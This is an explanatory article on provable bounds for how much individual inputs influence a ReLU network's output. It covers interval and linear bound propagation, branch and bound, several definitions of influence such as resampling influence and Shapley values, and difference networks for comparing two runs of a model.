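# Provable bounds on how much individual inputs can influence a neural network's output, and their limits

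## Neural networks, verifiers and certified bounds

A neural network computes its output from a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application. People who rely on the output often want to know how much one of those numbers matters. One answer is a provable bound, which guarantees that changing a single input, such as the applicant's income, moves the output by no more than a given amount as long as the other inputs stay within a stated range.

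Neural network verifiers are the programs that produce such guarantees. Much of the work on them concerns related questions, such as whether small changes to an image can alter the class a network assigns it. Bounding influence is a similar problem. For example, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) lists fairness among the properties a developer may want to verify. Fairness here means that the output should not depend too much on a legally protected attribute such as gender or race.

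### A network with two inputs

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed during verification.

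If every ReLU kept the same state for all inputs, the layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and anyone could read its largest value off the weights. The difficulty comes from units that are active for some inputs and inactive for others. A network small enough to check by hand has one of them:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2, with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1.

The network's hidden layer has two units, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x2), and its output is their sum. Since x2 is never negative here, ReLU(x2) always equals x2. The other unit's output is nonzero only when x1 + x2 is greater than 1.

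| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | f(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The ranges of x1 and x2 together form the input region, which here is a square. With more inputs, the region is a higher-dimensional rectangle, or box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input. Setting an input's two limits equal keeps it constant.

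Testing cannot prove a statement about every point in a box, because the box contains infinitely many points and a test covers only finitely many. For example, a unit of the same kind with ten inputs, ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9), each between 0 and 1, is active on only 1/3,628,800 of the box's volume. A test of a million random points has about a three-in-four chance of missing that region. Checking only the corners also fails, because the network ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) outputs ½ at both ends of the range from 0 to 1 but 0 in the middle. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines the verification problem as showing that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y.

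### Interval propagation

The cheapest way to cover a whole box replaces each number in the computation by an interval that is certain to contain it. Suppose a unit computes the sum w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, and each xi lies between li and ui. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight at its upper limit. It is largest in the opposite arrangement:

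lower limit = b + Σ max(0, wi)·li + Σ min(0, wi)·ui

upper limit = b + Σ max(0, wi)·ui + Σ min(0, wi)·li

If a ReLU's input lies in the interval [l, u], its output lies in [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in this form. A verifier applies the rule layer by layer until the verifier reaches the network's output.

For f, the sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and adding x2 gives [0, 2]. This result happens to be exact, since f reaches 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1). Interval bounds are too loose, however, to prove that the output never exceeds 2·x2. This is true because x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 − 1 is at most x2, and the ReLU therefore adds at most x2 to x2. To prove it, a verifier has to show that f − 2·x2, which simplifies to ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − x2, is never positive. Intervals give [0, 1] minus [0, 1], so the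 upper limit is 1. Reaching that limit would take x2 = 1 in the ReLU and x2 = 0 in the second term, which is impossible, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two terms sharing x2.

Singh and colleagues give an example where interval bounds are too loose to prove a true property. The property is that the first output of a small classifier stays above the second when each of its two inputs may differ by up to 0.3 from the point (0.3, 0.4). Interval bounds place the first output between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second between −1.3 and 1.6. Because these ranges overlap, they don't prove the property. A method that writes each unit as a linear expression in shared unknowns does prove it, showing that the first output exceeds the second by at least 0.11. If the inputs may differ by only 0.15, interval bounds are enough.

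### Linear bounds and the triangle

Linear bound propagation keeps track of shared inputs by enclosing each unit between two linear functions instead of two numbers. Weighted sums are already linear and need no approximation. Neither does a ReLU whose interval [l, u] lies wholly on one side of zero, since it is either the identity or the constant 0. Only an undecided ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, needs a substitute. Three inequalities hold for it throughout the interval:

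ReLU(y) ≥ 0, ReLU(y) ≥ y, and ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l).

In the plane, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the standard relaxation of a ReLU, an outer approximation that contains every true pair of sum and output along with some false ones. For the undecided unit in f, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper side is ½·(y + 1). At y = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to ½.

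A solver for linear programs (problems with linear constraints and a linear goal) can use all three sides at once, but this takes longer. Two related methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, keep the upper side and a single lower line, so they can calculate bounds by substitution alone. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, CROWN replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until a single linear expression in the inputs remains. The largest value of that expression over a box follows directly from the signs of its coefficients.

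For the question about twice x2, the ReLU has weight +1, so its upper line, ½·(x1 + x2), replaces it. Subtracting x2 leaves ½·x1 − ½·x2. The two occurrences of x2 partly cancel, which lowers the upper limit from 1 to ½, still above 0. The expression reaches its maximum at (1, 0), where the ReLU's input is exactly 0 and the triangle's upper side is farthest above the true function.

The lower line can be any line a·y with a between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the function. DeepPoly uses the same two slopes, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates. For f, the two areas are equal, and the rule selects a = 1. The resulting lower bound is x1 + 2·x2 − 1, whose minimum is −1, whereas a = 0 gives the bound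 x2 and hence the exact minimum of f, 0. A linear bound can therefore be looser than an interval bound. auto_LiRPA, a software library that derives such bounds automatically, offers interval propagation, CROWN, combinations of the two, and versions that optimise the bounds for a specific query.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by splitting the problem into two branches, one where an undecided ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is exactly linear in each branch. For f − 2·x2, the active branch gives x1 + x2 − 1 − x2 = x1 − 1, and the inactive branch gives −x2. Neither is ever above 0 on the square, and the two branches cover the whole square, so the output never exceeds 2·x2.

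Larger networks need the same step many times. The verifier bounds each branch, drops those whose bound settles the question, and splits the rest again, either on another ReLU or by cutting the box into smaller boxes. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier verification methods are special cases of this scheme. Those methods differ mainly in how they choose splits and how they bound a branch. For instance, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, searched over ReLU states and used a linear approximation of the whole network to infer further states from those already chosen.

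Good bounds matter because the number of branches can grow exponentially. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. They tested their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. They still proved several properties of these networks, because the search could leave many ReLUs unsplit.

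### What the answers mean

A verifier returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property fails (usually with a counterexample), or "unknown". A verifier is sound if its "holds" answers are always correct. Liu and colleagues define a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. They treat termination as a separate requirement. In practice, users set a time limit, which even a complete verifier can reach without an answer.

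Interval and linear propagation are sound but incomplete. For example, f never exceeds twice x2, but neither method can prove it. A proof needs an upper limit of 0 on f − 2x2, and the two methods give 1 and ½ respectively, so each would return "unknown". That result means the proof attempt failed and is not evidence of a violation. Soundness is also limited, because the proofs usually treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, while computers round. The survey by Liu and colleagues does not cover how floating-point rounding affects verification algorithms.

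No verifier is likely to be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, because exact verification is NP-hard. A verifier that answered every query in time polynomial in the network's size would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-hardness in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange corrected flaws in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

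The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3SAT as a network. Each of the puzzle's m clauses joins three statements or their negations by "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. Each statement becomes an input x, 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation is 1 − x. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which equals 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The query requires the clause values to add up to m, which for inputs of 0 and 1 happens only when every clause is satisfied. Because inputs can also take fractional values, the query also requires ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ to equal 0 for each input x, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. (The corresponding component in the 2017 proof also allowed values in between.) A verifier that can decide whether any input meets both conditions can therefore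 solve 3SAT.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even when all weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. But this is a worst-case result. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, the problem takes polynomial time, since a solver can try every combination of ReLU states and run a linear program for each. Incomplete methods avoid this search. For example, CROWN's running time grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units.

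### Certified bounds and witnesses

The effect of changing x1 while x2 stays fixed is the new output minus the old one. Let M be the largest effect that any change of x1 can have, over all values of x2. A sound verifier can prove that M is at most some number U, called the certified bound. U may be an overestimate, so it does not by itself show that an effect of that size can occur. For example, the network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) always outputs 0, but interval propagation only places its output in [−1, 1] and so certifies only that the effect of x1 is at most 2.

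A lower bound on M can be proved with a witness, which is a pair of inputs that differ only in x1 and produce an effect of size W. The witness proves that M is at least W, and anyone can check it by running the network twice. Pairs that nobody has tried could still produce a larger effect.

For f, the interval [0, 2] contains every output, so no two outputs differ by more than 2, and U = 2. Moving x1 from 0 to 1 with x2 = ½ raises the output from ½ to 1, which gives W = ½. With x2 = 1, the same move raises the output from 1 to 2, which gives a better witness, W = 1. These bounds place M between 1 and 2. The true value is 1, because the ReLU's output cannot rise by more than x1 does, and a verifier that bounds both runs at once can use the fact that x2 is the same in each. Branch and bound tightens the upper and lower bounds together. The pseudo-code in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear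 Neural Network Verification* (2017) improves both with every split and stops when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

The size of the gap depends on the method as well as the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this for a related quantity, the smallest change to an image that makes a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. The certified value is a lower bound on this quantity, and any successful attack on the image gives an upper bound. They compared CROWN with an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which gives the upper and lower lines of each ReLU the same slope. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 units, trained on small colour photographs, the certified change per pixel averaged 0.00134 under Fast-Lin and 0.00169 under CROWN, a gain of 26 per cent.

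## What the influence of one input can mean

The largest effect M is one of several quantities that people call the influence of an input. Others are the effect of a single change for a single applicant, the slope of the output at one point, and how often a random new value would alter the decision. In the same network, an input's influence can be large by one of these measures and small by another, so a bound on influence is of little use unless its user knows which quantity it bounds.

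Local definitions concern one point, such as one applicant's data, while global definitions cover a whole region or dataset. Definitions also differ in whether they concern the score or the decision. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a classifier as a network that computes one score, or logit, for each class and whose decision is the class with the largest score. The example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 has only one score, so suppose a lender approves an application when f is at least 1, which happens exactly when x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 2.

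### A single change

Write f(a, c) for the output when the input under study has the value a and the other inputs have the values c, the context. The effect of changing that input from a to b is

effect = f(b, c) − f(a, c).

This definition concerns the score and is local, so the same change to one input can have a different effect when the other inputs differ. In f, raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds x2 to the output. This raises the output by 1 when x2 = 1 but leaves it unchanged when x2 = 0.

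The size of an input's effect on the score does not determine whether it changes the decision. With x2 = 0.49, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.49 to 0.98, but the lender still refuses. With x2 = 0.5, raising x1 from 0.99 to 1 raises the score only from 0.99 to 1, but the lender now approves. To measure influence on the decision, one has to compare the decisions before and after the change rather than subtract the scores.

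The partial derivative, or rate of change, is the effect of a very small change in one input divided by the size of that change. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes software that calculates it at every point of a dataset by combining the weights with the slopes of the units, layer by layer. For f, the derivative with respect to x1 is 0 where x1 + x2 is below 1 and 1 where it is above. Where x1 + x2 equals 1, the slope jumps, so the derivative does not exist.

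At (0.2, 0.2), the derivative with respect to x1 is therefore 0. But moving x1 to 1 raises the output from 0.2 to 0.4, because the ReLU becomes active once x1 passes 0.8. So a derivative of 0 at a point rules out an effect only for changes too small to reach the next bend in the function.

The derivative at a point is a local measure of influence, but Pizarroso and colleagues also average it over a dataset to get a global one. If the data were spread evenly over the square, the average derivative of f would be ½ with respect to x1 and 1½ with respect to x2. Such averages can hide influence because positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, the network ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) has slope −1 on the first half of the range from 0 to 1 and slope 1 on the second, so its average slope over that range is 0 even though its output depends on x everywhere.

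Derivatives also depend on units. The slope per euro of income is a thousandth of the slope per thousand euros, so Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the inputs first. The effect of a change from 20,000 to 30,000 euros, however, is the same in either unit. Unlike the slope at one point, a bound on the slope over a whole region limits the effect of larger changes.

### Every context in a region

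The range of effect runs from the smallest to the largest value of f(b, c) − f(a, c) over all contexts c and all permitted changes from a to b:

range of effect = [min (f(b, c) − f(a, c)), max (f(b, c) − f(a, c))].

The range is a global quantity that concerns the score, and it depends on which changes are permitted. If every change can also be reversed, each effect appears with both signs, so the range is [−M, M]. The range is more informative if only increases are permitted. For x1 in f it is then [0, 1], so raising x1 never lowers the output, and for x2 it is [0, 2]. If the only permitted change is from 0 to 1, the range for x1 is still [0, 1], but the range for x2 narrows to [1, 2].

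The largest absolute effect discards the sign:

M = max |f(b, c) − f(a, c)| over all a, b and c in the region.

It is 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. One way to bound either quantity is to run two copies of the network side by side and bound the difference between their outputs.

Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, define the same quantity for computer programs in general and call it Range. For each context, they take the distance between the highest and lowest output that varying the input can produce, and then the largest such distance over all contexts. One of their examples reconstructs part of a calculation from "Growth in a Time of Debt", an economics paper cited in favour of austerity. The calculation averages growth rates within each of four countries and then across the countries. Norway has only one observation, so that observation has a quarter of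 the weight in the result. If growth rates can vary between −20 and 20 per cent, the analysis gives that observation an impact of 10 percentage points and every other observation at most 5.

Mazzucato and colleagues also propose a second measure, Outcomes, which counts how many different outputs varying the input can produce and again takes the largest count over all contexts. The two measures can rank the same inputs in opposite order. Their example is an aircraft landing alarm that computes a risk level from the angle of approach and the speed:

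| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −4 (misaligned) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle 1 (aligned) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Changing the angle can move the risk by up to 3 levels, and changing the speed by up to 2, so the angle has the greater Range. But in any one context the angle can produce only two different levels, while the speed can produce three, so the speed has the greater Outcomes. Range is more useful to a pilot worried about a sudden jump in risk, and Outcomes is more useful for judging how finely an input controls the result. A continuous output could take infinitely many values, so the analysis groups outputs into intervals and counts the intervals.

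### Three claims about size

"This input has an influence of 2" could mean that 2 is a ceiling, an example or a minimum. Let the spread s(c) be the highest output minus the lowest in context c when only the input under study varies. The table gives the strongest true version of each of these three claims for the inputs of f and of the landing alarm.

| Claim | Formula | x1 in f | x2 in f | Angle | Speed |
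|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most U in every context | s(c) ≤ U for all c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| At least W in some context | s(c) ≥ W for some c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| At least L in every context | s(c) ≥ L for all c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows agree because the best possible U and the best possible W both equal M. The last row instead gives the smallest spread over all contexts. In f, the spread for x1 equals x2, which can be 0, and the spread for x2 equals 1 + x1, which is never below 1.

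Treating a witness W as if it were L generalises from one context to all of them. For example, the aircraft's speed changes the risk by 2 levels when the angle is good but not at all when the angle is bad. The "k-bounded impact property" that Mazzucato and colleagues' analysis sets out to prove is a claim of the first kind only, an upper bound. A proof that the speed has an impact of at most 2 would still hold if the program ignored the speed.

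The claims also need different kinds of proof. A witness establishes W and refutes any proposed U smaller than its effect. A claim about L is harder to prove because, in every context, some change to the input must have a large enough effect, and that change may differ from one context to the next. Fixing the change in advance makes the task easier. For f, a verifier can try to prove that moving x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output by at least 1 for every x1, which is an ordinary statement about all points of a region. If it succeeds, L is at least 1. The claim about L may still be true even if no single change works everywhere.

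### Resampling an input

Worst cases can be very rare. The ten-input unit ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9) is active in only a tiny part of its box, yet each input has a largest absolute effect of 1, reached when the other nine equal 1. Measuring how often an input matters requires a probability distribution as well as a region.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace the input with a random value drawn from its distribution in the population, independently of everything else, and leave the other inputs as they are. For one person, the influence of the input is the probability that this replacement changes the decision. If d is the decision, a and c are the person's own values, and U is the random replacement, then

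influence = P(d(U, c) ≠ d(a, c)).

This is a local measure at the level of the decision. Averaging it over the population gives a global measure, which Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) call Average Unary QII (quantitative input influence) in *Supervising Feature Influence*.

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.2), whom the lender refuses, the influence of x1 is 0, because even x1 = 1 gives a score of only 0.4. The influence of x2 is 0.1, because the lender approves once x2 reaches 0.9. When x2 is at least ½, a random x1 leads to approval with probability p = 2·x2 − 1, so the old and new values of x1 lead to different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p). When x2 is below ½, the lender always refuses. Averaging over x2 gives an average influence of 1/6 for x1, and the same calculation gives 1/3 for x2. For the ten-input unit, with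 "output above 0" as the decision, the average influence is less than one in a million.

Datta and colleagues also allow influence to be measured on quantities other than an individual decision, such as a group's approval rate. In their example, a moving company's hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift weights, which are correlated. When an analyst gives every woman in the data a random gender, the number hired stays the same. Randomising lifting ability instead increases the hiring of women by 20 per cent. Correlation alone could not have shown which input affected the hiring rate. However, a group rate can hide changes to individual decisions. If randomising an input gets some women hired and as many others rejected, the rate stays the same even though the input matters to each of them.

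Drawing the new value independently also creates combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. Sen and colleagues consider credit decisions where young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One predictor uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses a weighted sum of both. All three make nearly the same predictions on real applicants. Varying income while holding age fixed distinguishes them, but only by testing them on unusual applicants, such as young people with high incomes.

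This matters because ordinary training places little constraint on what a predictor does with such applicants. Sen and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose a set of combinations makes up at most a share ε of the real data, and resampling an input moves a point from outside the set into it with probability γ. Then for any predictor there is another that disagrees with it on at most ε of the data and has an average influence of at least γ/2 for that input. For example, if ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.4, then for a predictor that ignores the input, there is another that agrees with it on at least 99 per cent of the data but changes its decision in at least a fifth of resamplings. They also show that if two predictors disagree on at most ε1 of the real points and ε2 of the resampled ones, their influences differ by at most ε1 + ε2. A bound over a box has the same problem, since the box contains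 every combination of the permitted values, however unlikely.

### Whether the network uses the input

Sometimes the question is only whether an input has any effect at all. Urban and Müller, in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, call an input unused if, with the other inputs fixed, every outcome the program can reach from one value of that input can also be reached from every other value. They were concerned with programming errors. Their example program should check whether a student has passed English, mathematics and science, but one faulty line stores the English result in the wrong variable and another tests mathematics a second time instead of science. The program runs without an error message but ignores the English and science results.

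The wording about reachable outcomes covers programs that make random choices or never finish. Urban (2025), in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, points out that neural networks always finish and always give the same output for the same inputs, which simplifies the definition. An input is used if two runs that differ only in that input end differently. It is unused if

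f(a, c) = f(b, c) for all a, b and c in the region.

For the score, an input is unused exactly when its largest absolute effect M is 0. A certified upper bound of 0 on M therefore proves that the network does not use the input, and a single example with a nonzero effect proves that it does. A certified upper bound above 0 does not show whether the network uses the input.

The same definition applies to decisions, where it is easier to satisfy. If x2 in f is restricted to values up to 0.4, the score still responds to x1, by as much as 0.4, but it never exceeds 2·x2 and so stays at or below 0.8. The lender refuses everyone in this region, so x1 is unused for the decision. Urban gives a practical example from work with the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, in which a network warns that a landing aircraft may overrun the runway. The aim is to prove that the predicted risk stays the same when only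 the altitude varies within a certain range.

Urban classifies this independence as a form of global robustness because it must hold across the input space. Most verifiers instead check local robustness, which concerns small changes around one given point. Proving independence from a protected attribute such as gender would show that the attribute itself never changes a decision in the region, though other inputs correlated with it may still do so.

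### Inputs that stand in for each other

All the definitions so far change one input at a time, and this can miss inputs that duplicate each other. Take the function

g(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2),

again with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Lowering x1 to 0 leaves it at 1, because x2 is still 1, and lowering x2 alone also changes nothing. Lowering both removes the whole output. Adding the two separate effects would give 0, when the joint effect is −1.

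Over the whole square, however, the network uses both inputs. When x2 is 0, the output equals x1, so the largest absolute effect of x1 is 1, and by symmetry the same is true of x2. The spread for x1 is 1 − x2, which is 0 at the point (1, 1). The strongest claim of the form "at least L in every context" is therefore L = 0 for each input, even though the output at (1, 1) depends entirely on the two together.

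Datta and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, a classifier that accepts only people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either input alone makes no difference, but changing both does. They found that such cases are common in practice. They trained a classifier on the "adult" dataset, which records personal attributes and whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, each input had zero influence on its own.

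Their remedy is to resample sets of inputs jointly. The marginal influence of an input is then the extra change from adding it to a set already resampled. If the inputs to g at (1, 1) are replaced by 0 instead of a random value, lowering x1 first changes nothing, and lowering x2 afterwards causes the full drop of 1. In the opposite order, x1 causes the full drop, and no fact about g favours either order.

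The average over coalitions avoids the choice by averaging over all orders. A coalition is a set of inputs that keep their actual values while the remaining ones take background values, and the Shapley value is the weighted average of an input's contribution to every coalition of the other inputs. Datta and colleagues explain the weights as a random procedure: pick the size of the coalition uniformly, then pick a coalition of that size uniformly. With only two inputs, x1 joins either an empty coalition or one containing x2, with equal weight. If h is the function and (0, 0) supplies the background values, the Shapley value of x1 at a point (x1, x2) is

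½·(h(x1, 0) − h(0, 0)) + ½·(h(x1, x2) − h(0, x2)).

For g at (1, 1), this gives ½·1 + ½·0 = ½ for x1 and the same for x2, which add up to the output of 1. For f at (1, 1), it gives ½ for x1 and 1½ for x2, which add up to 2. These values are averages and do not predict what replacing one input by its background value would do. In g, changing x1 from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1 if x2 is still 1, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is already 0.

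The Shapley value is local because it explains one given point, although it draws on many contexts. Boetius and colleagues apply it to the score and fill in absent inputs from a background dataset, averaging over its entries. Datta and colleagues apply the same averaging to the probability that a decision changes. The values depend on the background. For example, if the background point for g were (1, 1) itself, both inputs would receive a value of 0.

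### Which question each definition answers

The last two columns of the table compare the influence of x1 in the two example functions. Local quantities refer to the point (0.2, 0.2) for f and (1, 1) for g. The decision for g is whether its output is at least ½.

| Definition | Question | Local or global | Score or decision | x1 in f | x1 in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one change | What would this particular change do here? | Local | Score, or decision if compared directly | 0.2 (x1 raised to 1) | 0 (x1 lowered to 0) |
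| Rate of change | How steeply does the output respond here? | Local, global if averaged | Score | 0 | 0 (downwards) |
| Range of effect, increases only | Which effects can an increase have anywhere in the region? | Global | Score | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Largest absolute effect | How far can this input alone ever move the output? | Global | Score | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling probability | How often would a random new value change the decision? | Local, global if averaged | Decision | 0, average 1/6 | 0, average ¼ |
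| Average over coalitions | What share of this output, relative to the background, goes to this input? | Local | Usually score | 0 | ½ |
| Input usage | Can this input alone ever make a difference? | Global | Either | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an applicant at (0.2, 0.2) is refused and asks whether a higher x1 would have helped. The applicant needs to know how that change would affect the decision, and in this case it would not have helped. An engineer who fears that a faulty sensor will report a wildly wrong x1 needs the largest absolute effect across all contexts, because the fault may occur in any of them. An auditor who must confirm that a lender's network ignores a protected attribute needs a proof that the network does not use it. Either an average effect of 1/6 or a worst case of 1 would rule this out.

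## Difference networks that compare two runs of one model

The effect of an input is the difference between two outputs, but a verifier bounds the output of one network. A difference network runs two copies of the original network and outputs one result minus the other, so any bound on its output is a bound on the effect.

### Building the difference network

Take the example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 again, with both inputs between 0 and 1. To bound the effect of x1:

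1. Copy the network, including all its weights and biases.
2. Feed the same x2, which is the context, to both copies.
3. Give x1 a separate value in each copy, a in the first and b in the second.
4. Subtract the first copy's output from the second's.
5. Ask a verifier for the minimum and maximum of the result over the region.

Step 4 produces the function

D(a, b, x2) = (ReLU(b + x2 − 1) + x2) − (ReLU(a + x2 − 1) + x2).

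This difference network is an ordinary ReLU network with three inputs, so existing verifiers can process it unchanged. If the original network has n inputs, the difference network has n + 1 inputs and twice as many hidden units as the original.

The limits on a and b determine which changes the bound covers. It covers a single change if a is fixed at 0 and b at 1, and every change if both range from 0 to 1. To cover only small increases, one can replace b with a + d, let d range from 0 to 0.1, and require a + d to be at most 1. Without the last requirement, the bound would still be sound but would also cover values of x1 outside the input's range.

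Some verifiers only decide yes-or-no queries, such as whether D is at most U everywhere in the region. Finding the smallest provable U then takes several queries. For arbitrary changes of x1 in f, the search can start from a witness with an effect of ½ and the interval bound of 2. A query at the midpoint, 1.25, succeeds and becomes the new U. The next midpoint, 0.875, fails, and the counterexample is a new witness with an effect above 0.875. Each settled query at least halves the gap, so ten of them shrink it from 1.5 to less than 0.0015. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" long before the gap is that small. The smallest bound it can prove depends on how well its relaxation captures what the two copies have in common.

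### Three calculations on the example

Suppose first that x1 changes from 0 to 1. In the first copy, the ReLU receives x2 − 1, which is never positive, so the output is x2 and lies in [0, 1]. In the second copy, the ReLU receives x2, which is never negative, so the output is 2·x2 and lies in [0, 2]. Bounding the copies separately and subtracting gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. Neither endpoint can occur, because each needs x2 to be 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. Linear bounds keep x2 as a shared symbol, so the difference becomes 2·x2 − x2 = x2, which has the exact range [0, 1].

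That calculation was easy because neither ReLU was undecided. Now let x1 rise by at most 0.1 from any starting point in the box. Write s for x1 + x2 − 1, the sum that the first copy's ReLU receives. The second copy's ReLU receives s + d, with d between 0 and 0.1. The x2 terms outside the ReLUs cancel, leaving

ReLU(s + d) − ReLU(s).

Both sums range from −1 to 1, so a verifier has to relax both ReLUs. If it relaxes each one independently, the largest possible difference is the upper side of the second copy's triangle minus the lower sides of the first copy's:

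½·(s + d + 1) − max(0, s).

This reaches its maximum of 0.55 at s = 0 and d = 0.1. The true maximum is 0.1, because a ReLU's output never rises by more than its input does. The lower limit is also loose, at −0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that raising x1 never lowers the output.

The verifier has made full use of the shared x2 here, so the error has a different cause. Near s = 0, the triangle allows a ReLU to output anything from 0 to about ½, so the relaxation permits ½ in one copy and 0 in the other. This happens even when d = 0 and the two copies are identical, so making the change smaller does not remove the error. A method that keeps only one lower line per ReLU can give an even looser bound. CROWN's rule gives that line a slope of 1 here, which raises the bound to 1.05, while plain intervals for the two ReLUs would give 1.

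The remedy is to relax the difference directly. For any s and any d of at least 0,

0 ≤ ReLU(s + d) − ReLU(s) ≤ d.

If both ReLUs are inactive, the difference is 0, and if both are active, it is d. If only the second is active, the difference is s + d, which lies between 0 and d because s is not positive. When d is negative, the difference lies between d and 0. For increases of up to 0.1, the rule gives [0, 0.1]. This is exact, since raising x1 from 0.5 to 0.6 with x2 = 1 raises the output by 0.1.

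The table extends the comparison to larger changes. "Separate intervals" means bounding each copy's output and subtracting the bounds. "Separate triangles" means that the copies share x2 but each ReLU is relaxed independently.

| Permitted change of x1 | Separate intervals | Separate triangles | Difference rule | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
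| Increase of at most 0.1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.55] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |
| Any increase | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Any change | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

The last row lowers the certified bound on x1's largest absolute effect from 2 to 1, the size of the best witness.

### Tracking differences between two networks

In a deep network, errors from early layers grow as later layers multiply and add them. Differential verification therefore bounds the difference between the two copies of every unit, layer by layer, instead of only at the output. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) developed this approach in *ReluDiff* for a related problem. They compare two networks with the same layout but different weights, such as an original and a compressed version with rounded weights, and try to prove that the outputs differ by less than some ε for every input in a region.

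A weighted sum can change the difference between two networks in two ways. It scales the difference that has already built up, and it adds a new difference wherever the weights or biases disagree. If y1 and y2 are the values entering a layer in the two networks, with weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2, then

new difference = W1·(y1 − y2) + (W1 − W2)·y2 + (b1 − b2).

In one of Paulsen and colleagues' examples, a unit computes 1.9·x1 − 2.1·x2, and rounding turns this into 2·x1 − 2·x2. The rounded version is larger by 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1 when x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 5. In both versions the input to the ReLU can be positive or negative, but the rule for differences shows directly that the outputs differ by between 0 and 1.1.

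The network in this example has two hidden layers with two units each. Bounding the original and rounded versions separately gives a range of [−25.76, 22.93] for the difference in their outputs. Merging them into one network and using ReluVal, a general verifier based on symbolic intervals, narrows this only to [−21.36, 19.13]. ReluDiff obtains [−0.53, 6.81] in one pass.

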